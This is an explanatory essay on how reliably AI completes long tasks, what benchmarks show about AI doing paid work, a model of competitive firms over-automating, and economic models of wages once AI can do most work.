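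Zhao also ran four experiments in which two openly available models did the same opening steps as part of a shorter task and a longer one. In all four, the models did worse on those steps in the longer task, partly because it came with more material to read. So a long task can be harder from the start, which is another reason to divide it up where possible.

The essay *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats the length of a task as a measure of its difficulty, much like an opponent's rating in chess, instead of assuming that risk accumulates as the task goes on. In the simplest version, the chance of success is *T*/(*T* + *t*), where *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. An AI with a *T* of four hours would therefore succeed at one in 11 tasks that are 40 hours long.

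These models give similar results for tasks about as long as *T*, but very different limits on how long a task can be if it must almost always go right. If *T* is four hours, a constant risk means that the AI is 99% reliable on tasks of up to three and a half minutes. With *k* at 0.6, the limit is about 12 seconds. METR fits another curve, which by Ord's account puts the 99% limit about twenty times higher than the Weibull does and fits the data slightly better. Nobody knows the true limit, which an employer would need to know before leaving the AI's work unchecked.

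### How well AI does paid work

The argument that capable AI will not remain a companion depends on the abilities behind good conversation also letting it do much paid work. Conversation is an easy test of whether AI is worth using in place of an employee, because the user checks every reply without being paid and can correct a misunderstanding in the next sentence, and a poor answer rarely does any harm. Several benchmarks instead test AI on finished pieces of work.

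OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (2025) consists of tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's on just under half of the tasks. Each task comes with full instructions at the start and requires a single product, so the benchmark leaves out the work of finding out what a client wants. The win rate is also not quite the *p* in the formula, since an employer might accept a report that is slightly worse than an expert's, or lose a customer over one that is much worse.

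Success was far rarer on work from real freelance contracts. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture and video production, and asked evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. The average project had cost about $630, so at that success rate, trying the AI first would have saved money only if each attempt, including the check, cost less than $16. The index excludes projects that require talking to the client during the work, which would presumably have been even harder.

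Both of these results date from autumn 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. METR, whose measurements cover a longer period, estimates how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, which is the *T* of the previous section. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a *T* of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

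The 12-hour figure had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks that January, only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human completion times METR uses could shift the results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though it would barely change the rate of improvement.

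METR warns against reading an eight-hour result as a day's work in a real job. Its human testers knew as little about the task as a new employee would, so someone familiar with the project would have been faster. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and AI performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole rather than only by automatic tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for information. The tasks they could complete 80% of the time were only a sixth to a quarter as long as those they could complete half the time.

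Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the newest version of these measurements on 20 November 2026, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI continued to improve exponentially at some of the work. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

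Those weaknesses affect whether conversational ability carries over to work. Judging an argument is much more like good conversation than debugging a program is, yet AI is better at debugging. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, but nothing comparable exists for judging arguments. A model can therefore discuss philosophy pleasantly for hours and still not judge philosophical arguments well enough for an employer to pay for it. Plenty of the work that agents now do well also requires no conversational charm.

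Unlike these benchmarks, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at work that the company's own staff needed done. It estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

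With the costs in the earlier example, the break-even success rate is about 15%. In seven months, the longer tasks would have gone from just below that rate to clearly above it. OpenAI's real costs are different, and these figures are the company's estimates of how well its own product works.

The same figures offer a rough check on the models of task length. If typical tasks in the two groups take three hours and six hours, October's 46% success rate on the shorter tasks implies 21% on the longer ones under a constant risk of failure, or 31% under a Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6. The actual figure was 35%. For March, the two models predict 5% and 11%, and the actual figure was 13%. The Weibull curve is closer both times, although the longer tasks may also have been of an easier kind.

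Agents' success also varied with the type of work. They completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve a finished model to users. A researcher's job can include both, so an employer would do better to compare costs task by task than to ask whether AI can do the whole job.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI with the length implied by METR's measurements of the same models. The benchmark length is 33 times higher, and a similar comparison for Google gives 41 times. By his numbers, the task length inside OpenAI was about 12 minutes in September.

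The direction of this gap is believable, given what METR says about tidy tasks, but its size is less certain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that two- to 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a small change in the success rate could move a 12-minute estimate down to two minutes or up to 30.

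This dispute matters mainly to employers that want to stop checking the AI's work, because a system that is 80% reliable for 12 minutes at a time still needs somebody to check its results. When an employer checks every result, the AI in the example has to succeed only a little more than one time in seven.

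## Does competition make firms automate more than suits them all?

An employer comparing a wage with the cost of an AI system has no reason to consider how the worker spends that wage. But when laid-off workers spend less, most of the lost sales fall on other firms. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) built a model in which this demand externality leads firms to automate more than is good for the firms themselves. They revised the paper in June 2026, adding qualifications that limit the result.

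### Why each firm goes too far

The model has *N* identical firms in one sector. A worker costs *w* per task and AI costs *c*, so each automated task saves *s* = *w* − *c* and displaces one worker. Displaced workers recover a share *η* of their lost income from new jobs, benefits or other sources. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on the sector's goods, so each displaced worker removes

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

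from the sector's sales. The firms charge the same price and split the sector's revenue equally. A firm that lays somebody off therefore bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the loss, and its rivals bear the rest.

If a worker costs $100 a day and AI can do the same task for $30, the firm saves $70 by automating. The displaced worker recovers $30 of the lost $100 and would have spent half of the remaining $70 in the sector, so the sector loses $35 of sales. With seven firms, each loses $5. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these proportions to illustrate their results.

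Firms also pay to fit AI into their work, and they automate the easiest tasks first. If a firm has already automated a share *α* of its tasks, the next one costs *kα* to integrate. In the example *k* is $100, so the task at the 20% mark costs $20 a day to integrate and the task at the 65% mark costs $65. The firm stops when the saving no longer covers the integration cost and its own lost sales, which happens at

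*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

That is 65% in the example, since $70 − $5 = $65. If the seven firms chose one rate together to maximise their joint profit, they would count all of the lost sales and stop at

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*,

or 35%.

If each firm has 100 tasks, its daily wage bill starts at $10,000. When all seven firms automate 35% of their tasks, each makes $612.50 a day more profit than before AI. If one firm then raises its share to 65%, it gains another $450 a day and costs each of its six rivals $150. If all seven do so, each gains $450 from its own decision but loses $900 from its rivals' decisions, leaving its daily profit only $162.50 higher than before AI.

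The firms can foresee this outcome and still automate more than suits them all. Rivals' layoffs reduce a firm's revenue by the same amount however much the firm itself automates, so automating 65% is its best choice whether the others automate everything or nothing.

A monopolist would bear the whole loss and choose 35% unprompted. The gap grows with the number of firms:

| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Daily gain per firm from automating | Workers' total income (100 before AI) |
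|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $613 | 76 |
| 2 | 53% | $459 | 63 |
| 7 | 65% | $163 | 55 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | 51 |

With very many firms, the owners end up no richer than they were before AI, and the workers have lost about half their income.

### Cheaper AI and better AI

If integration costs nothing, a firm automates either all of its tasks or none. Suppose AI costs $60 a day, which saves the firm $40, and each layoff removes $60 of sales. With two firms, each bears $30 of that. For each task, a firm's daily profit changes as follows:

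| | The rival keeps its workers | The rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm keeps its workers** | $0 | −$30 |
| **The firm automates** | +$10 | −$20 |

Each firm is $10 better off if it automates, whatever its rival does. Both therefore automate and both lose $20, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

A monopolist in this sector would keep its workers, since automating would save it $40 but lose it $60 in sales. If a second firm entered, both would automate and both would be worse off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that this prospect can deter new firms from entering, in which case nobody automates but customers are left with less competition.

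The dilemma arises only when the saving from automation, *s*, is less than the sales lost, *ℓ*, so AI must not be too cheap. In the seven-firm example, where a layoff removes $35 of sales, AI that does the work of a $100 worker would have to cost more than $65 a day for the dilemma to arise. If it costs $30 and there are no integration costs, automating every task maximizes the firms' joint profit as well as each firm's own.

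Falling integration costs therefore widen the gap at first and later close it. When *k* is $100, the seven firms automate 65% of tasks, though 35% would be best for them. When *k* is $65, they automate everything, though 54% would be best. Once *k* falls to $35, the owners would jointly choose full automation.

In the revised paper, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against taking this last case as good news, because the comparison counts only profits and the displaced workers still lose their wages. If a dollar of wages counts as much as a dollar of profit, the best amount of automation in the seven-firm example is zero, because each displaced worker loses $70, as much as the employer saves.

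A lower price for AI raises the automation rate each firm chooses and the best joint rate by the same amount, as long as both are between zero and 100%. AI that produces more per task has a different effect, because it lets a firm take sales from its rivals. Suppose each firm sells $100 worth of goods per task and AI produces 10% more than a person. Each firm then automates about 73% of its tasks instead of 65%, while the best joint rate stays at 35%. All seven firms expand equally, so none gains market share, and the extra output only lowers the price of their goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

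The lower price hurts sellers but helps buyers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure, which adds up money incomes, understates what people gain from more productive AI. Their basic result has the same weakness. Firms in the model always sell everything they make, so when laid-off workers spend less, the price falls and buyers still get the same quantity of goods. If workers were the sector's only customers, its price would fall in proportion to their income, so they could still buy everything it makes and would be poorer only in what they buy from other sectors.

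### Which policies change the decision

An automation tax can make each firm pay for the sales its rivals lose when it automates. The right rate is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or $30 a day per automated task in the seven-firm example. A firm then gains $70 − $30 − $5 = $35 from the next task before integration costs, so it stops automating at 35% of tasks. An inexact rate can still help. If the government returns the revenue to the firms as fixed payments, a tax of $15 recovers three-quarters of the lost profit, but a tax of $60 leaves profits as low as they would be with no tax.

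Without a rebate, the owners would rather have no tax, because the $30 tax would leave each firm earning $437.50 a day less than before AI, while with no tax it would earn $162.50 more. The government could instead give the revenue to the displaced workers, which would raise *η* and reduce the tax needed. In the example, the tax would settle at $21, with about 46% of tasks automated. Workers' total income would be 78% of its old level, up from 55%, but automation would add only about $80 a day to each firm's profit. Workers and owners can both gain from the tax only if the owners get enough of the revenue back.

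The government would also have to know how many tasks each firm had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records. These would easily show that a firm had closed a call centre, but it is harder to count the tasks a law firm has automated when AI drafts its contracts and lawyers check them. A tax in only one country could also push the work abroad.

In the model, a basic income adds the same amount to demand however many people the firms lay off, so it does not change what a firm gains by automating one more task. A tax on profits does not affect the decision, because a firm that keeps 80% of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. Giving workers a share of profits reduces automation somewhat, since they spend part of it in the sector. But even if the seven firms gave their workers all of their profits, they would still automate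 61% of tasks. Firms would not do this voluntarily, because a firm that gives its workers a dollar gets back only seven cents in sales.

Agreements between firms to limit automation tend not to last. Suppose all seven firms agree to automate no more than 35%, then one leaves and automates 65%. The remaining six would then do best to automate 40%. The firm that left gains $912.50 a day from automation, up from $612.50 as a member, so each of the others is tempted to leave too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms can't easily observe how much their rivals have automated. Large layoffs are easier to observe. When the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said publicly that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary.

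An agreement within a single industry would achieve little in any case. The example assumes workers spend half their income in the sector, far more than they spend in most industries. If an industry receives 1% of workers' income, each layoff costs it 70 cents a day in sales, and its seven firms would automate only 0.6 percentage points more than suits them. Other industries would lose most of the spending, so they would have to join the agreement too.

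The most direct objection is to the result about basic income. Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, argues in Forward Future that the conclusion was built into the assumptions. He thinks people with a guaranteed income could afford to retrain, start a business or wait for a better job, all of which would raise *η*. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas agree that a higher *η* narrows the gap, and say their result does not apply to every kind of basic income.

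The effect would have to be large, however. If a basic income raised the share of income that displaced workers recover from 30% to 40%, the gap between the automation rate the firms choose and the rate that would be best for them jointly would narrow only from 30 percentage points to about 26. Santens cites a study of the dividend Alaska has paid its residents since 1982, which found no effect on overall employment. This is some evidence that such payments don't stop people working, but it doesn't show that people who lose their jobs find better-paid ones.

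Santens also argues that the harm comes from requiring people to have jobs to have incomes, not from automation itself. The model partly supports him, since layoffs would cost other firms nothing if displaced workers lost no income. He wants automation to go as fast as it safely can, with a tax to pay for the dividend, whereas Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want the tax to slow automation down. But they too recommend a basic income, funded from profits, if AI is so cheap that automating everything maximises profit, because there would then be no excess automation for a tax to correct.

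Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, later supported an automation tax but proposed letting firms avoid it by sharing their gains, for instance through lower prices or a four-day week at full pay. The shorter week would help maintain demand if it saved jobs. Lower prices are less of a concession, since competition often forces firms to cut prices anyway.

### Where the lost spending goes

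The results depend on the sector actually losing the $35 in sales. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spent 30% there, the seven firms would automate 63% of tasks instead of 65%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that rich owners already have the everyday goods they want, so they save most of any extra income or spend it on luxuries, which makers of everyday goods cannot quickly switch to producing.

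The $30 a day that firms pay for AI becomes income for the AI developer, its staff and its suppliers, but the model does not include any extra spending by them. If they spent half of that money in the sector, it would replace $15 of the $35. Integration costs also become income for someone.

Whether firms automate more than suits them all depends most on the share of income that displaced workers recover. If workers recover all of it, *η* is 1, *ℓ* is zero, and the firms automate 70% of tasks, which is also the best joint rate. If displaced workers move to jobs that pay 20% more, each layoff adds $10 to the sector's sales, but the firm responsible receives only $1.43 of that. The firms then automate about 71% of tasks when 80% would be best for them jointly, so the government should subsidise automation instead of taxing it.

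Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect *η* to be below 1 because earlier research found that displaced workers suffer large and lasting losses of earnings. That is good evidence about displaced workers, but a sector's sales depend on everyone's income. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* gives the textbook reply to fears about automation, which is that consumers eventually spend what they save on cheaper goods on other things, and this creates jobs. Those jobs may go to people who weren't laid off, so total spending can recover even if many displaced workers' earnings never do. The commentary also warns that government spending and interest rates may respond too slowly to prevent disruption in the meantime.

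Lower wages would reduce the incentive to automate. If the wage fell from $100 to $60, the saving would drop to $30, and the seven firms would automate 27% of tasks when 9% would be best. The excess would disappear only if the wage fell to $30, the cost of the AI, and a wage that low would do little to help the workers or the firms that sell to them.

A more fundamental objection is that interest rates would adjust. Automation moves income from workers to owners, who save more of it. In an economy without frictions, the extra saving pushes interest rates down until people borrow and invest enough to replace the lost spending. The sector may still lose sales, but the economy as a whole does not, so there is no reason to tax automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this but argue that the tax is still justified if interest rates are already near zero and cannot fall far enough, or if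 displaced workers cannot borrow against their future earnings.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models an economy in which workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital save part of their income because they value wealth for its own sake. When AI can do more tasks, workers' share of income falls. If the central bank does nothing, consumption drops, firms have less reason to invest, and output can fall even though productivity has risen. If the bank instead uses interest rates to keep everyone employed, investment rises first, and workers eventually consume more than they did before because the growth in output outweighs their smaller share of it.

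The central bank may not be able to manage this alone. Full employment initially requires lower real wages, and because employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise. Later, weak spending by workers may require an interest rate below zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies or cuts to labour taxes, though they do not say a slump is the most likely outcome. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), at the Bank of Canada, similarly conclude that AI adoption in a single sector makes it harder to stabilise employment in the short run, and that its effect on inflation depends partly on how the central bank responds.

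A subsidy could also correct the firms' choice in the seven-firm example. If the government paid employers $30 a day for each task a person still did, automating a task would save them $40 instead of $70, the same as under the $30 tax. Owners would much prefer this to a tax, but taxpayers would have to fund it.

The case for slowing automation is therefore strongest during a rapid transition, when many people lose their jobs before new ones appear and the central bank cannot make up for the lost spending. It is weaker if AI spreads slowly enough for wages and interest rates to adjust and new jobs to appear.

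### Faster adoption and excessive adoption

Competition can make firms adopt AI sooner without making them adopt too much of it. In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, Ganz (2026) sees the layoff model as a version of Karl Marx's coercive competition, in which firms adopt labour-saving machines to avoid falling behind their rivals and together undermine the economy they all depend on. In the basic model, firms do undermine the economy together, but they face little pressure to keep up with their rivals. A firm that keeps all its workers while its six rivals automate 65% of their tasks loses $1,950 a day in sales, but it would lose those sales even if it automated too. It misses out on the savings from automation but does not lose customers to its rivals.

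In practice, competition would often push firms to automate. A firm with lower costs can cut its prices until a rival that still relies on people has to automate or close. This pressure would exist even if every displaced worker immediately found an equally good job. In that case, customers would pay less, nobody would lose income, and the automation would not be excessive in the model's sense.

Ordinary price competition is enough to support the argument that capable AI will not remain a companion. If competition also makes firms automate more than suits them all, employers themselves could have a motive to support limits. Even then, the seven firms would jointly choose to automate 35% of their tasks. They would want a complete ban only if each layoff cost the sector at least as much in sales as it saved in wages.

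Nobody has yet shown that firms are automating too much in this sense. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a vulnerability, not a current crisis, and say that layoffs have not reached the scale at which the effect would be easy to detect. They suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. That test could easily be misleading, because profits can rise despite the excess, as they do by $162.50 a day in the seven-firm example. Profits could also fall simply because competition forced firms to pass the savings on to customers. To measure the excess, researchers would have to estimate what the firms would have earned if all of them had automated less.

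## What happens to wages when AI can do the work?

The pressure to put AI into paid work depends partly on what AI does to pay, since an employer saves less by replacing someone whose wage has already fallen. The average wage is the product of two numbers:

average wage = labour share × output per worker,

where the labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. AI that takes over tasks tends to lower the first number and raise the second. Suppose each worker produces $100 an hour and receives 60% of it, so the average wage is $60. If AI cuts the workers' share to 50% but raises output to $130, the wage rises to $65. If output rises only to $110, the wage falls to $55. Output has to rise by 20% to make up for that loss of share.

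### How automation can raise or lower pay

A task model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explains both changes. It divides production into tasks, each done by a person or a machine. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it compete for work in the remaining tasks, which pulls wages down. This is the displacement effect. But there is also a productivity effect. The machine makes the product cheaper, as AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out, and customers spend what they save, which raises demand for people in the remaining tasks.

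If software does bookkeeping for almost nothing, accountants can cut their fees, and more small firms will pay for advice. Accountants may then earn more while bookkeepers earn less. Wages are most at risk from what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, in which a machine is only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces. Such a machine displaces as many workers as a much better one would but creates little new spending.

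Technology can also create new tasks, which raise wages if people do them better than machines. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) doubt that new tasks would raise wages once AI can do everything people do. The new job of writing prompts for an AI system, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, typing it, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did before. An AI system that can do each of these steps can do the new job as soon as it exists.

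### A wage measured in compute

Restrepo's model of AGI keeps the tasks but removes the limit on what machines can do. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*m*,

where *L* is hours of human labour, *Q* is the compute assigned to the work, and *m* is the compute needed to match one hour of a person's work. If no amount of compute is enough, *m* is infinite. AGI makes *m* finite for every kind of work, including physical work, which AI does by controlling machines. Restrepo also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

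Some work is a bottleneck, meaning output cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more of it or its value rises without limit. Producing energy and delivering goods are likely examples. Other work, such as crafts, hospitality or customer support, is supplementary. People value it, but the economy can grow without more of it.

In the long run, AI does at least part of all bottleneck work. Suppose compute does everything except deliveries. As compute grows, factories make more goods, but the same drivers can carry only so many. The value of one more delivery keeps rising, while the compute needed to make that delivery stays the same. Eventually the delivery is worth more than anything else the compute could do, so its owners switch some of it to deliveries.

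People can still work as drivers, but they now compete with compute. An hour of a driver's work frees *m* units of compute for other uses, so no employer will pay more for the hour than those units could earn elsewhere:

wage ≤ *m* × price of compute.

If a chip can do an hour of someone's work in half an hour, that person's hourly wage is capped at half of what an hour on the chip earns elsewhere. The cap is $2 when the chip earns $4 an hour and $50 when it earns $100, even though the worker is equally good at the job in both cases.

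People earn most in the work that would take AI the most compute to do, which isn't necessarily the work they find hardest. Suppose a chip needs three minutes to do the bookkeeping a person does in an hour, but two hours to do the plumbing they do in an hour. At $4 per chip-hour, that person can earn at most 20 cents an hour from bookkeeping and $8 from plumbing.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. The proof relies on a hypothetical zone without AGI. If workers earned an average of $30 an hour before AGI and $25 afterwards, a representative thousand of them could move to the zone, work as they used to and produce $30 an hour each. The rest of the economy would lose only $25 an hour for each of them, so total output would rise. But a competitive market already maximizes output,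 so the average cannot stay below $30. Some workers could still earn less than before, because the proof covers only the average.

The labour share of income still tends to zero, because compute grows while the number of people stays roughly constant. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of compute. Workers then receive at most half of all income when there are 100 units of compute, 10% when there are 900, and 1% when there are 9,900. Their pay need not fall, but the owners of compute receive nearly all the growth.

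Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) puts the world's AI compute in 2025 at about 10^22 operations per second. If AI needed as many operations as a brain, that compute would match 10,000 to a million people. To match eight billion, it would have to grow 8,000-fold to 800,000-fold, which would take 13 to 20 years if it doubled every year. AI may need far fewer operations than a brain for many jobs, but these figures suggest that compute could still be scarce when AGI arrives.

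Wages approach the cap, which is the cost of having AI do the same work, gradually if AI can already do a job but compute is too expensive. If compute is plentiful and AI merely lacks the ability, one technical advance can cut pay suddenly. For example, a specialist might earn $80 an hour because few people have the skill. If an advance lets AI do an hour of this work in half an hour on a chip that earns $100 an hour elsewhere, the specialist's wage drops to $50 an hour.

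### Whether workers would gain from here

Thompson and colleagues consider the gains to workers "much less assured". Restrepo's proof compares AGI with an economy with no automation, but today's workers already earn more because machines do part of the work. People in a zone without AGI could not simply keep today's computers, because they would have to pay as much for compute as firms that use it for AGI.

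In Korinek and Suh's model, a machine does an automated task exactly as well as a person, and the tasks complement each other, so doing one well makes the others more valuable. The table applies their formula with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, a value they also use. A wage of 1 is what workers earn without automation.

| Tasks that machines can do | Wage, 4 machines per worker | Labour share, 4 machines per worker | Wage, 8 machines per worker |
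|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 80% | 3.2 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 64% | 3.8 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 42% | 3.9 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 20% | 2.8 |
| 90% or more | 1.0 | 20% | 1.0 |

With four machines per worker, automation raises wages until machines can do about 55% of tasks. After that, wages fall because people crowd into too few remaining tasks. Once machines can do 80% of tasks, there are more people than the remaining tasks need, so some work alongside machines and everyone earns what a machine earns. That wage is no lower than before any automation, as Restrepo's proof requires, but it is about 60% lower than when machines could do half of the tasks.

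Building more machines can prevent or delay a fall in wages. When machines can do 80% of tasks, the wage is 1.0 with four machines per worker and 2.8 with eight. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, in which wages fall if AI learns new tasks faster than investors build the machines to do them.

They simulate this race in four scenarios. In "business as usual", machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages and output both grow by roughly 2% a year. If AI takes over all tasks within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it does so within five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but leaves some that remain hard to automate. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, when there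 is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

The 20-year and five-year dates come from a guess the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, so the simulations are better evidence about the order of events than about their timing. The recovery could also be much slower. In a model by Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017), in which only capitalists and skilled workers save, real wages fall at first and can take generations to rise again.

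Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute would keep growing, since somebody has to pay for it. If AI remains more expensive than people for many tasks, investors may stop adding compute long before it is abundant. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that wages would necessarily match what workers add to output. The owners of AI could become rich enough to dominate politics and change how the economy distributes income.

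### Physical work as a bottleneck

Bara's reply to Restrepo relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking or handling objects can require far more computing than mathematics, even though people find mathematics harder. If an essential physical job needs more compute than the world will ever have, the wages of the workers who do it have no effective cap.

Suppose cognitive and physical work each earn half of national income, regardless of how much of each is done. Once AI does all the cognitive work and people do all the physical work, workers receive half of national income, so their wages rise with the economy instead of reaching a cap.

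In Bara's numerical example, the labour share starts at 100%, falls to 50% when AI takes over cognitive work after about 11 years, and reaches zero when AI takes over physical work after about 92 years. These dates depend heavily on the inputs. Bara assumes compute grows by 22% a year. If it doubled every year instead, AI would take over physical work after 27 years. But the example has only about 500,000 full-time workers, and replacing four billion would take another 13 years even at the faster pace.

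Bara accepts that the labour share survives permanently only if compute stops growing or some essential physical work is impossible to automate at any cost. The second condition is hard to believe, since human bodies already do this work on a few meals a day. A long delay in automating it is much more plausible. Some workers could also escape the cap because customers insist on a person, as they do in sport.

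### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Average wages never fall below their level before automation in Restrepo's model or in Korinek and Suh's basic one, but they can in Hanson's growth model, where labour can come from people or machines. While machine workers are too expensive, wages in Hanson's model rise with output per person. Once investors start buying machine workers, competition keeps wages in line with the cost of owning one, so wages fall as fast as computer prices. If those prices halve every two years, a $40 wage falls to $20 after two years and $1.25 after ten.

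With Hanson's numbers, the economy grows by 45% a year instead of 4.3%. The number of machine workers grows even faster, so output per worker, counting both people and machines, falls.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. He argues that AI would greatly enlarge the workforce while some essential resources, such as land, stayed fixed. If land receives 10% of income, doubling both the workforce and capital raises output by only 87%, and wages fall by 7%.

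At that rate, the workforce and capital would have to grow a thousandfold to halve the wage. Barnett's case for a crash within 20 years is stronger if AI multiplies faster than factories, roads and railways. If land and this slower capital together receive 40% of income and do not grow, each doubling of the workforce cuts the wage by 24%, and a thousandfold increase cuts it to about a sixteenth of its old level.

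Korinek and Suh also find that adding a fixed resource that receives 10% of income to their "business as usual" scenario makes wages peak after about ten years instead of rising forever.

New technology could offset the shortage, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. He expects progress to slow eventually, because even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This calculation shows that growth must slow at some point, but it gives little reason to expect a slowdown within a century.

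In an economy without AI, wages can't stay below what workers need to survive, because starvation would shrink the workforce until labour became scarce and wages rose again. AI workers need energy but no food, so competition with them could keep wages below that level.

Noah Smith's argument about comparative advantage seems to support the opposite conclusion. In the example of the doctor and the AI engineer, the doctor still sees patients because the compute is worth more in engineering. Barnett replies that comparative advantage determines who does which work but does not guarantee that the work pays enough to live on.

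Suppose compute becomes so plentiful that the amount needed for an appointment would produce only $50 of value if used for engineering instead, down from $2,000. An AI appointment then costs $50. Since it is worth as much as five appointments with the doctor, the doctor can charge no more than $10 for each. Restrepo compares AI to a very large country trading with a small one. The large country makes both goods, and its costs determine the prices the small country can charge.

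Smith and Barnett therefore disagree mainly about what will be scarce. If compute is scarce, an hour of human work saves compute, which is expensive but which people don't need to live. If compute is plentiful but land and energy are scarce, AI lowers wages while competing with people for the land and energy they need for food and heating. Smith's preferred limit on data centres would help people by keeping compute expensive and leaving them more land and energy.

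The models make different assumptions about returns to scale. Restrepo assumes that doubling both compute and labour doubles output, which keeps the price of compute from falling towards zero. Hanson assumes diminishing returns, and Barnett expects them once technological progress slows. Compute is clearly scarce now, as Anthropic's trouble renting enough of it shows, but this is weak evidence that it will still be scarce after decades of building more.

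People with other sources of income could avoid poverty even if wages were very low. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that wages will collapse while living standards rise, because people also have income from other sources, such as investments. The same could happen in Hanson's model if people keep a constant share of all capital. A person who owns nothing would depend on government payments or charity.

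### How closely AI has to substitute for people

AI can affect people's wages without being able to replace them completely. Economists measure how interchangeable two inputs are by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is 2 and labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI, employers use about 2% more AI for each hour of labour.

In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), more AI lowers the labour share if *σ* is above 1, but it lowers the wage only if *σ* is above about 3. Between these values, workers receive a smaller share of total income, but total income grows enough that they earn more.

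The second threshold depends on ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles. If ordinary capital receives a share *b* of income, and AI receives a share *s* of what AI and labour earn together, then 1% more AI changes the wage by

(1 − *b*)*s* − (1 − 1/*σ*)*s* per cent.

The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect. They are equal when *σ* is 1/*b*, which is about 3 if ordinary capital receives a third of income. In Yango's main case, *σ* is 2 and *s* is about 21%, so 10% more AI raises output by 1.4% and the wage by 0.35%, and lowers the labour share by 1%. If *σ* were 5 and *s* were the same, that increase in AI would lower the wage by about 0.3%.

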